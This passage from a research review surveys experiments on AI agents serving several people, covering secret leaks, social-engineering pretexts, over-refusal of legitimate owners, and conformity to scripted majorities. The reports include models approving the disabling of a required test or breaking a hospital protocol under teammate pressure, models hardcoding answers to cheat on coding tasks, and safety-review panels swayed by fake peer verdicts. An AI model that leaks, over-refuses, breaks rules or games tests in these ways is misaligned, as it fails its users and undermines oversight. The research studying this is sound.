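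General caution would explain more of the table. If competing requests from several people make a model more cautious, it will disclose less to everyone, so privacy will rise and utility will fall. Both changes occurred in GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B. Their combined scores fell by about 7, 4 and 1 points respectively when several users were present, so how well they distinguished authorised users from others changed much less than how readily they disclosed information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's combined score fell by about 14 points. It still served nearly every authorised user but disclosed content to unauthorised users more often.

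One possible reason is that Claude put the secret into the conversation by helping authorised users. Once an agent has answered the HR director, the protected figures are in its earlier replies, and it could easily repeat them to the next person. A model that refuses the director has less to repeat. Qwen3-30B is evidence against this explanation, since it served about 90% of authorised users in company and still leaked very little. Comparing how often Claude leaks before and after its first authorised disclosure would test the idea.

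Models can also respond differently to pressure. *PrivDrift* (2026), a study of secrets that users mention in conversation, found that the strongest level of persuasion reduced leaks from GPT-OSS-120B and increased them from Qwen3-VL-235B. Some models may treat pressure as a warning sign and others as a reason to comply.

The control can't distinguish between these explanations because removing everyone else at once took away the authorised users, the competing requests and much of the text. A more informative version would add one colleague at a time, starting with someone who only makes unrelated small talk. It would also need a colleague who supports the attacker. The other users in Muses-Bench pursued their own goals, so the experiment measures the effect of other users being present but not the effect of consensus pressure.

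The four models arranged a valid meeting 15 to 32 percentage points more often when one organiser spoke for all the participants than when the participants spoke for themselves, with the same calendars and constraints. Keeping track of several people is evidently difficult for an agent even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

### When the intern outranks the director

Human social engineers often use impressive job titles. In the test of conflicting instructions, each user has a numerical authority level, and the agent should follow the user with the highest level. Yang and colleagues made a version in which the most junior title, typically an intern, had the highest level, and they explained in the prompt that authority depended on who owned the task.

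In the controls, three of the four models scored within a point of their previous accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, so it seems to have relied partly on seniority despite being told not to in the prompt. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 12.5 points. A similar bias could help a senior colleague get something that belongs to a junior one. But the titles in this test were genuine, and accuracy measured whether the answer met the requirements in the instructions, such as a word limit, so the test doesn't show how the models would treat someone who lied about being a director.

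Conflicting instructions were a bigger problem than titles. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when users' instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3 dropped less, from 94.2% to 91.2%.

### An office made of simulations

The agents in Muses-Bench had an easier job than Priya's in one respect, because their instructions contained a correct list of who was allowed to see what, whereas real permissions are often scattered across old messages and people's memories. The agents sometimes leaked information even with the list in their instructions.

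The conversations also differed from open group chats because each user wrote to the agent in a private session and received a separate reply. The agent saw all the messages together, but Tom would not have seen Lena's, and no colleague could have objected to his story or warned the agent about him. The results therefore apply most directly to an assistant that many people message separately.

All the users were simulated. Human raters gave 60 sampled cases from the access and meeting tests an average plausibility score of 4.2 out of 5, but plausible cases can still leave out the history and loyalties of a real office. When GPT-4o-mini replaced DeepSeek-V3 in simulating the users, the access results for three models changed little, apart from higher utility for Qwen3-30B. Success at arranging meetings fell by up to 28 points, so those figures depend heavily on which model simulates the users.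 The matched controls covered only four models, all now superseded, and the comparison of Qwen3-30B's leaks uses 104 pairs of conversations, about half as many as for the others.

### Refusing the wrong person

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studied over-refusal in a related situation. An agent works for one principal and talks to an outsider in a separate channel, for example to sell the principal's car. The outsider uses flattery, ultimatums and false urgency to try to learn the lowest acceptable price. The agent can fail by leaking information or giving in, and also by refusing its principal's reasonable requests.

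Nine of the thirteen models failed in fewer than 20% of cases. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The three worst models over-refused in 67% of their conversations and leaked in only 3%. Many of these failures happened before the researchers gave the models any instructions about loyalty.

Li and Shi acknowledge that they didn't run the same three models with only one party present, so the models might be just as unhelpful in that setting. The control by Yang and colleagues provides some evidence that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, wasn't, since it became helpful as soon as the other people had left.

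Warning an agent to distrust outsiders can make it distrust its owner. Li and Shi wrote a prompt that described the other party as an unverifiable stranger whose credentials and urgency were negotiating tactics. The prompt helped some of the better models. But in a separate set of 12 cases, it led the agent to refuse its owner nine times, for instance when the owner wanted help with a self-review. After the researchers labelled each message to show whom the agent was talking to, it refused only three times. Some over-refusal therefore comes from confusion about identity, which clearer labels can reduce.

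The researchers argue that there is a structural trade-off between leaking and over-refusing, because none of their prompts or training methods reduced both to low levels. Their evidence supports this for the methods they tried, mostly on small models, but it is weaker support for a claim about all models. In Muses-Bench, GLM-5.3 leaked less than Claude Sonnet 5 and also served more authorised users, which could not happen if every model shared the same fixed trade-off.

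An agent's position between the two extremes also depends on the task. *GateMem* (2026) tested assistants with shared memory in hospitals, offices, schools and households. The software told the assistant who was asking, and some of the requests used social engineering. In the office cases, GPT-5.4 with the full history answered 89.6% of legitimate requests correctly but broke access rules in 33.9% of the cases that tested them. In Muses-Bench the same model looked secretive instead, scoring 95.9 for privacy and only 57.9 for utility. The results probably differ because Muses-Bench labels one resource as restricted and lists the names, while GateMem's office cases spread permissions over some 240 turns among about 18 people and change them along the way.

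### Leaks that nobody asked for

An agent can also reveal a secret while answering an innocent question. *MuPPET* gives an assistant private notes about its owner, such as a health condition that rules out extra shifts, and has a colleague ask about the owner's availability. Its 562 conversations take place in workplace teams of 20. To isolate the effect of the group, the researchers gave models the same material and told them either that one colleague would see the reply or that the whole group would. Both versions included a note on who should not learn the secret.

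GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 14.2% of the one-to-one cases and 26.7% of the group cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.9% and 23.5%. Only one of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked less in a group, and the difference was slight. In the matched control in Muses-Bench, the presence of other users instead made three of four models safer, but the tasks differ. An assistant that controls access using an explicit list can become cautious and refuse, whereas one answering a routine question has to notice that part of a helpful explanation is unsuitable for some of its readers. With *N* readers and *K* private facts, it has to get *N* × *K* combinations right, or 100 for five secrets in a team of 20.

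The researchers also asked the models separate questions about who was present, who already knew the secret and who should be told. Small Llama models often lost track of the participants. Stronger models could answer many of these questions correctly but still leaked the secret, so better tracking alone won't stop the leaks. Strict privacy instructions cut GPT-5.5's leaks in the main test from 49.0% to 9.3%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82.0% to 65.8%.

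Agents may find it easier to keep information private in smaller groups. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested eight models in chats of three to six participants. The models leaked between 16% and 30% of private items, about the same as when an agent passed messages between two people. The two settings used different scenarios, so this isn't a direct test of group size. Agents competing against one another revealed less about their own users, which Wang and Jiang attribute to competition making them more guarded.

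Models are much better at protecting secrets that are irrelevant to a task than relevant ones. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested teams whose members share a system of agents, with no malicious users and strict privacy instructions. A single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task. It disclosed 35.7% of private details attached to something it needed, such as the medical reason why a colleague was unavailable at ten o'clock, and 42.9% of facts that only looked relevant to the decision. Newer models had the same difficulty. As single agents, GPT-6 Astra disclosed 19.3% of the facts they should have withheld and Claude Fable 5.1 disclosed 40.3%, counting a fact if it came out in any of three runs.

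This suggests why a pretext can succeed where a direct question fails, as happened with Jarvis on Discord. A story about an audit makes salaries look relevant, and relevance seems to make a model more likely to disclose information even when nobody is lying. GateMem offers similar evidence. In its medical cases, more of GPT-4o-mini's failures came from indirect questions than from blunt demands. One relative asked which of two patients a record belonged to, and some of the memory systems revealed this in their answers.

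Two benchmarks from September 2026 include situations closer to Tom's. *MSI-Bench* (2026) tests voice assistants when one speaker asks for an action that another speaker controls. The other speaker has clearly approved the action, clearly rejected it or not yet decided. *CoSec* (2026) places an agent in a community with fixed roles and norms, then varies how a member frames a request and what authority they claim. It also includes attempts to make the agent store a false rule and apply it later, much as Ash did with its constitution.

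## Experiments on whether models yield to a majority

In the tests of shared assistants, no attacker had a supporter the way Tom has Lena. Researchers have mostly measured consensus pressure by adapting a 1950s experiment in which groups of students gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines.

### Asch's lines

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments on groups of seven to nine male students. An experimenter showed them a line and asked which of three others had the same length, and they answered aloud in turn. All but one were working with Asch and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student sat near the end of the row and heard most of the others answer before he did.

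People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students in Asch's main series accepted the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did so, while some did nearly every time. In a separate series, Asch varied the number of opponents:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (%) | 3.6 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 31.2 |

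Adding a third opponent more than doubled the errors, but enlarging the majority further made little difference. Unanimity mattered more. When the student had a partner who gave the right answers, errors fell by three quarters. Errors fell to 9% even when the partner disagreed with the majority by choosing a worse line. If the truthful partner joined the majority halfway through, the student began to yield about as often as someone who had never had a partner.

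The result has replicated well. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports an error rate of 33% among Swiss participants, and 25% when they were paid for correct answers. It also cites an analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%.

In interviews, some of the students in Asch's experiments said they had decided that the majority must be right. Some said they had wanted to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves. Psychologists now distinguish *informational influence*, in which people treat other people's answers as evidence, from *normative influence*, in which people want to fit in. A language model can use other answers as evidence, and it doesn't have to face classmates after the test, so a change of answer in these tests doesn't show that it felt any pressure.

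### An early version for models

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, an early benchmark of conformity. They gave 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, first alone and then after six other agents had answered. The other agents were scripted text. The main measure was the harmful revision rate, which Weng and colleagues call the conformity rate:

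harmful revision rate = questions right alone but wrong with the group ÷ questions right alone.

When the group gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1-405B went along with it at a rate of 10.0%, GPT-4o at 24.4% and the small Qwen2-7B at 95.3%. GPT-4o's rate rose to 37.9% when the other agents had answered correctly in earlier rounds. When the other agents had been wrong in earlier rounds but were now right, Llama 3.1-405B gave wrong answers to 43.2% of the questions it had answered correctly alone.

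Someone who wants to mislead an agent could therefore benefit from being right for a while first. But the rate counts changes to any wrong answer, even one that nobody in the group gave, so it also includes ordinary inconsistency. All these models are now old.

### How many people, and how plausible an answer

Newer models still conform, but only towards answers that are plausible to them. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers asked each model to fill in the missing word in ten sentences and repeated each request 100 times to measure how strongly the model favoured each word.

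They then made the task multiple-choice. The model chose 100 times alone, and 100 times after the prompt had listed the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 other "participants". These invented participants all chose whichever word of a pair the model had picked less often alone. The size of the effect is

Δₙ = *s*ₙ − *s*₀,

where *s*ₙ is the share of trials in which the model chose the group's word after *n* participants had given it, and *s*₀ is the share when it answered alone.

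When the group chose another of the model's favourites, the average shift was 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 with ten. With ten participants, words that the model had never produced itself gained 30 points if they were close in meaning to its favourite, 24 if they were moderately close, and none if they were very different. The average shift grew as the number of participants rose to five, then changed by less than 3 points. Asch similarly found that students conformed no more when facing fifteen opponents than when facing four.

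A large majority could not get these models to choose an absurd word, whereas a few of Asch's students yielded even when the lines differed by seven inches. The 49-point shift is also less worrying than it sounds, because several words can complete a sentence well and switching between them is not a mistake.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could move a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents. They didn't test this, since every trial was a fresh conversation with a single message. The process they describe resembles how Ash came to follow a hostile constitution on Discord.

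### Whose majority, and whose ally

Lena could point out that she and Tom are on the same team as the agent. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tests whether such a label matters. The researchers gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, and showed them wrong answers from seven peers. The peers were again text in the prompt. The researchers labelled the model and its peers in three ways: as members of a meaningless "Group Blue" or "Group Green", as AI assistants or humans, and by model family. They then counted how often a model gave up its own answer for the group's wrong one.

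Without group labels, the models yielded to the majority 13.3% of the time. With labels, they yielded an average of 16.7% of the time when the peers belonged to their own group and 7.6% when the peers belonged to the other group. Colour labels had the largest effect, with a Group Green majority persuading Group Blue models only 4.2% of the time.

The models also followed AI peers slightly more often than human ones, adopting the wrong answer 17.4% of the time when the peers were labeled as AI assistants and 11.8% when they were labeled as human. The human figure is not reliably different from the 13.3% without labels, so labeling peers as human did not clearly make the models less likely to follow them.

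Soffer and colleagues then added an ally who gave the correct answer. The table shows how often the models followed the wrong majority when they answered immediately and when they reasoned first.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7 → 8.1 | 16.4 → 7.1 | 21.4 → 8.0 |
| From the other group | 7.6 → 5.6 | 5.2 → 3.9 | 8.3 → 5.3 |

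An ally who gave the right answer kept most of Asch's students from conforming, but did little for these models. When the majority came from the model's own group, an ally from the other group made the model more likely to conform. Soffer and colleagues say that allies from the other group amplify the majority's effect. The results also fit a simpler description, that when the two groups disagree, the model leans towards the answer from the group that shares its label. An outsider who gives the right answer would then make it look like the other group's view.

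Earlier studies that Soffer and colleagues review found conflicting effects of allies without labels. A few correct answers among the peers reduced conformity in a study of visual tasks, but a single correct ally increased it in most models in a study of multiple-choice questions. The effect of an ally therefore seems to depend on the task, and an owner shouldn't count on one sensible colleague in the channel to stop an agent from yielding to the majority.

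Reasoning before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels. Most current agents reason before they act, so the figures for immediate answers probably overstate how easily they yield. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, also raised the average by following the unlabelled majority 40.8% of the time. No other model exceeded 16.9%, and the average without Llama-3.2-3B would have been about 11%.

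### Friends, experts and other models

A source's expertise matters much more than whether it is human. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, February 2026) tested four models on yes-or-no questions about reading comprehension, reasoning and morality. One sentence in the prompt reported that friends, domain experts or other language models (one, three, five or nine of them) had all given the same answer. The models saw no messages from the group and no arguments for the answer.

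The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had all endorsed it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models | Wrong with no group, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Morality | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

The last column matters because a model that would have been wrong anyway also appears to follow the group. Friends had about as much influence as other models. On reading comprehension, nine other models added about 5 percentage points to the error rate, while nine experts added about 25.

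Bajaj and Tiganj made the group right half the time, so its answer carried no information overall. The models couldn't know that, and deferring to nine experts is usually sensible. Deferring is harder to defend on the reading questions, where the prompt included the relevant passage.

In another experiment, one person disagreed with one model. Answers seldom changed, but when the person was an expert, between 81% and 95% of the changes were towards the person's answer, depending on the type of question. When the person was a friend, most changes were towards the model's answer.

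The four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) are far from the current best. Asking a model whom it trusts is also a poor substitute for testing it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that older models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but chose the algorithm more often when they had to pick between the two and both had the same record.

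### Authority or agreement

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) compared claims of authority with claims of social consensus on the same five models in August. A user asserted a wrong answer to a question about an image, such as a clock face or a pathology slide, and supported it with one of these claims. For social consensus, the models had only one user's report that others agreed, with no actual group present. A similar report persuaded Claudius that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg".

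In one version, the model received the claim along with the question; in the other, it received the claim after answering. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed from the correct one to the user's wrong one.

| Model | Authority, with question | Consensus, with question | Authority, after answer | Consensus, after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.0 | 39.0 | 47.0 | 44.2 |
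| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5 | 14.6 | 26.0 | 24.4 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Grok 4.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 14.5 |
| Average | 45.1 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 41.3 |

On average, appeals to authority swayed models more when they came with the question, and appeals to consensus swayed them more after they had answered. Islam and colleagues conclude that social pressure works better than authority when pressure is repeated. However, their "multi-turn" version contains only one message of pressure, so it tests whether a model keeps its answer after a single challenge rather than under repeated ones. The shift toward consensus also came mainly from Claude and Grok, while authority remained slightly more effective on GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini.

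Stating the wrong answer changed more answers than appealing to authority or to a group did. It changed 57.9% when it came with the question and 51.7% when it came afterwards. Much of what looks like deference may therefore be a response to reading a confident wrong answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tests this by removing the speakers.

### What happens to a panel of reviewers

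An owner might try to protect an agent by having several models vote on whether a request is safe. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested such a panel in August with six open models. Each reviewer judged a piece of content alone, then judged it again after seeing six lines of text under first names such as Noah and Ava. All six lines stated the wrong verdict in the main test and an abstention in the control.

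One harmless item asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six reviewers called it safe on their own but unsafe after reading the six lines. The table shows how often they flagged harmless content as unsafe across six datasets.

| Condition | Average reviewer | Majority of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers give the wrong verdict | 87.5% | 100% |

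Voting normally helps because a majority can overrule individual mistakes. If the reviewers err independently and each wrongly flags a harmless item with probability *p*, at least four of the six will do so with probability

*P* = Σ C(6, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)⁶⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 4, 5 and 6.

At *p* = 30%, the panel is wrong about 7% of the time. At *p* = 87.5%, it is wrong about 97% of the time, so voting makes things worse. The actual panel was wrong 100% of the time because the reviewers' error rates were unequal and most of them flagged nearly everything, so there was always a majority.

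The reviewers made the same errors because they had all read the same misleading text, not because they influenced one another. Similarly, Doug and Mira reached the same verdict because they asked the same Discord account. A panel that voted before reading anyone's opinion would still have had a 21.6% error rate.

Pressure to answer "safe" had much less effect. When a reviewer disagreed with its peers, it switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time but to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. The panel's rate of missing harmful content rose only slightly, from 6.3% to 7.7%. So a group of troublemakers could easily get this panel to block harmless requests, but would find it harder to get a harmful one through. This is somewhat reassuring for Priya, although these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the proprietary models that Hu and Qu also tested varied widely.

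### From answers to actions

Nearly all these tests ask for an answer to a question, where agreement can be good evidence. Suppose that *n* people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability *q*. If they all say yes, then

odds of yes afterwards = odds before × (*q* / (1 − *q*))ⁿ.

With *q* = 60%, five independent answers that agree multiply the odds by about 7.6. If four people copied the fifth, their answers together multiply the odds by only 1.5. A model that moves towards a majority may therefore be reasoning well about the facts but misjudging whether its sources are independent.

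Permission doesn't accumulate like this. If neither Tom nor Lena may release the salary sheet, ten more colleagues without that right can't authorize it either. Their agreement is evidence only about whether Priya approved, and they may all have heard that from Tom. An agent also has options that a multiple-choice test leaves out, such as asking Priya. Conformity on such a test therefore suggests a possible problem, but it can't be used to estimate how often an agent would send the file.

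Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, tested models on decisions more like the real one in November. They wrote 480 workplace scenarios about subjects such as hiring and medical privacy, and a model had to proceed, block the case or send it for review. In one condition, scripted peer comments hinted at a wrong decision without stating one. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose correctly 77.6% of the time alone, 75.2% after neutral comments, 65.5% after explicit recommendations and 61.2% after the hints. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 77.0% alone to 29.2% after the hints.

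A vague sense that the team leans one way can thus do at least as much damage as an open vote. Most errors disappeared once the models learned what the other agents had decided privately. Sheshanarayana and colleagues interpret this as the models correcting a false belief about the group. But most of the private decisions were correct, so the models may have just followed a better majority. The models also only named a decision and had no tools to carry it out.

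The most direct evidence on actions comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), also published in November. In a software task, a teammate asked the model to approve disabling a required test. In a simulated hospital, a teammate asked for a fourth attempt to insert a breathing tube, which the emergency protocol forbade. Wu and colleagues then added teammates who backed the request, without changing the request or the rule. The added teammates followed scripts, but they spoke during a running task, and in the software case an approval counted only if the change went through.

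The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model approved, by the number of teammates who wanted it to.

| Task and model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 | 43 | 48 | 43 |
| Software: Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Software: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital: GLM-5.3 | 19 | 28 | 28 | 42 |
| Hospital: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 | 42 | 33 | 22 |
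| Hospital: Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Hospital: Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the software task, Opus 5.5's approval rate resembled Asch's results, rising sharply with the first few supporters and then not clearly changing as more were added. Team size alone did not cause the rise, since Opus approved in 8% of runs when the other fifteen teammates were neutral, compared with 43% when they all backed the request. The rise for GLM-5.3 is also unlikely to be chance. The increases for Fable, Kimi and Opus in the hospital are too small to be sure of, since most cells contain only 36 runs.

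This is good evidence that a group can get some current models to break a rule when one person usually can't, and that other models refuse even a group. The experiment differs from Tom's case because disabling the test was against the rules no matter who asked, whereas sending the salary sheet is fine if Priya asks. Wu and colleagues varied the number of supporters, but not whether any of them reported the approval of someone entitled to give it. With more supporters, the model also read the request more times, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

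The stakes also seem to matter. In related tasks where only one person asked, Opus 5.5 sometimes approved switching off a faulty test, but it always refused when disabling a check could have harmed someone.

One insistent teammate can also sway a model without any supporters. In another of the study's tasks, the model had to divide supplies with a teammate and find the split worth most to both sides together. The leading models accepted a weaker offer in 6% of runs when the teammate was reasonable, and in 81% when the teammate pressed hard, used guilt and threatened to walk away. The resulting deals still kept 95% of the greatest possible value, and a deal slightly below the best is usually better than none, so the failure was less severe than the 81% suggests. The test combined these tactics, so it can't separate the effect of guilt from that of the others.

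A model may even infer a majority from a single agent's claim. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put three AI agents in a team chat with a scripted fourth and gave each a coding task that could not be completed honestly. The scripted agent either said that it had cheated and that everyone did, said that it had reported the problem honestly, or said nothing. The three real agents could read and post in the chat.

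| Model | Cheated, silent peer | Cheated, honest peer | Cheated, cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated almost every time whatever the peer said, and GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its work without reading the message. The overall difference was therefore small, even though the message had a large effect on DeepSeek, which was still undecided when the peer spoke. Some agents treated this one message as a group rule. One Kimi agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", meaning that the team wrote the expected answers directly into its code.

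In these tests of actions, the honest peer is the nearest equivalent to Asch's truthful partner. It cut DeepSeek's cheating by 33 points, although there was no majority to oppose. In a smaller set of teams that mixed models from different companies, an honest peer did not reduce cheating. The Claude agents did not need an honest peer's help, and most reported the cheating peer to the user. Hardly any agent objected in the chat, where the others could have read it.

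## Whether models respond to the group or to a repeated statement

When six people in a conformity test write that the answer is B, the model reads six names and the same statement six times. If it switches to B, the cause may be the group or just the repetition. Most experiments on majorities can't separate the two because they don't include a condition that repeats the statement without the group.

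Hu and Qu, who also tested the panel of safety reviewers, supplied the missing comparison in July 2026.

### The same sentence without a speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu asked six open models each multiple-choice question twice. They took the first answer from the probabilities that the model gave to the option letters, and noted which wrong option it rated highest. They then showed the model its own answer, inserted six lines asserting that wrong option, and asked the question again. They always took the most probable answer, so random variation couldn't cause a change. The six-line format comes from *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), which always attributed the lines to six simulated peers. Hu and Qu kept the assertion but varied its speaker, and in some versions attributed it to no one.

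Their main measure is the harmful revision rate, which here means the share of correct first answers that the models changed to wrong ones the second time. The table gives the average rate over the six models and seven sets of questions.

| What the model read before answering again | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
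| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| Six named people, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| A panel of six expert professors | 79.4% |

Without the third row, a researcher would compare the experts with the request to double-check and credit them with 69.1 points. The third row splits that figure in two:

79.4 − 10.3 = (66.5 − 10.3) + (79.4 − 66.5) = 56.2 + 12.9.

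About four fifths of the effect remains when the repeated statements have no speaker, and attributing them to experts adds 12.9 points. With bare speaker labels, the rate is on average 9.1 points lower than without labels. The six neutral reminders are arguably a fairer baseline because they also show the model six lines, but even against that baseline, the text without speakers accounts for most of the effect.

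The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Person labels raised the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 68.6% to 77.8% but lowered it for Qwen2.5 7B from 91.8% to 60.9%. The experts contributed between 1.6 and 29.7 points, depending on the model. Most of that came from the sentence introducing the panel, and the word "Expert" in front of each line added little.

### What "no speaker" means

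Unlabelled text may still have an apparent author, because the model may take it as the word of whoever asked the question. Hu and Qu also tested two sources that don't look like the user's own opinion. The rate was 67.7% when the wrong answer appeared in a corrupted log and 80.4% when it appeared in a retrieved reference. In other tests, it fell to 15.2% when the lines asserted an option that didn't exist, and rewording each line made almost no difference.

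The source did matter in one respect. On two of the models, the rate fell from 97.0% with no source to 52.0% when a clause said the same text came from an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat an assertion as evidence and give it less weight when the context makes it look like noise. This explanation fits their results better than deference to people does.

The effect may be smaller outside multiple-choice tests. When Hu and Qu hid the options from the same two models, the models changed 75.4% of their correct answers after seeing the text without a speaker, but they changed about 49% when asked to double-check. The text therefore added only 26.5 points, and the experts added 2.1 more.

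The tendency can also help. When the six lines with no speaker gave the right answer, the models corrected 63.1% of their initial mistakes, so a model that ignored all such text would miss those corrections.

An owner who asks the agent why it changed its answer may learn little. Hu and Qu asked the models to justify their harmful revisions, and when the pressure was not attributed to any speaker, 95% of the explanations gave reasons based on the subject matter. The models also assigned their new wrong answers an average probability of 92%, so checking for low confidence would not have exposed the errors.

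### One voice several times, or several voices once

Hu and Qu next varied the number of lines in tests of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One version repeated a line without a speaker, and the other gave each line a different named speaker. The table shows the harmful revision rates.

| Version | One line | Two lines | Three lines | Six lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
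| Different speakers | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

The line with no speaker influenced the models more than the lines with speakers at every length. One statement was enough, and repeating it made it less effective, so "repetition" is a misleading name for the cause in this experiment. Hu and Qu think many identical lines may start to look like tampering. Adding a second speaker increased the effect somewhat, but further speakers added little.

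This isn't quite a comparison between one persistent person and a crowd, because the repeated line belonged to nobody. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, came closer in January. They gave 13 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, two tables that disagreed about a detail of something fictional, such as a building. One table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The models generally favoured the agency. The researchers then strengthened the user's side in three ways and measured the average shift in the models' preference:

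- A second user posted an identical table, which shifted it by 34 points.
- The same user's table appeared twice, which shifted it by 30 points.
- Both users' names appeared on a single table, which shifted it by 6 points.

In the first two cases, all 13 models came to favour the social media version. Nearly all of the second supporter's influence came from the second copy of the text. This is the most direct evidence that one person who posts a claim twice can sway a model about as much as two people who each post it once. Telling the models to consider the sources and disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original preference.

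Some models respond to the number of sources. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested four models in November on false claims about invented people and attributed the claims to invented news outlets. The table gives the percentage of these claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets |
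|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0 | 71 | 34 |
| Phi-4 14B | 21 | 62 | 90 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 61 | 76 | 100 |

For Llama 3.2, three copies of a report from one outlet were no more persuasive than a single report, so the whole increase in persuasion came from the additional outlets. Both repetition and extra outlets affected Phi-4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, and reports in different words were the most persuasive for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

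Llama 3.2 3B was also among the models that favoured repeated information in the study by Schuster and colleagues. The difference may be due to the tasks, since the model chose between two conflicting versions in that study but decided whether to believe an undisputed claim in this one. Both situations occur in group chats. Lena's support might add a lot when nobody contradicts Tom, but much less when Priya has already said no.

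### Do the results hold for frontier models?

The models Hu and Qu tested date from 2023 and 2024 and have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. They answered immediately, whereas most current agents reason first. Reasoning first halved conformity in the experiments by Soffer and colleagues. Greater size alone may not help, because within the Qwen family the speakerless rate rose from 62.1% for the smallest model to 91.8% for the largest.

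No study here has tested a frontier model with a control that presents the statement without a speaker. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested current frontier models and found that ten participants shifted a model's choice towards another of the model's own favourite words by between 33 points, for Claude Opus 5.5, and 73 points, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the prompt always attributed the word to participants. A single participant produced almost half of the average shift. Reading the word once may have had a large effect, or the models may have deferred to that participant.

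Wu and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 gave in more often to larger groups in their software task. They could settle the same question for that task by having one teammate make the request sixteen times. If approvals rose as much as they did with sixteen teammates, the number of people would not be the cause.

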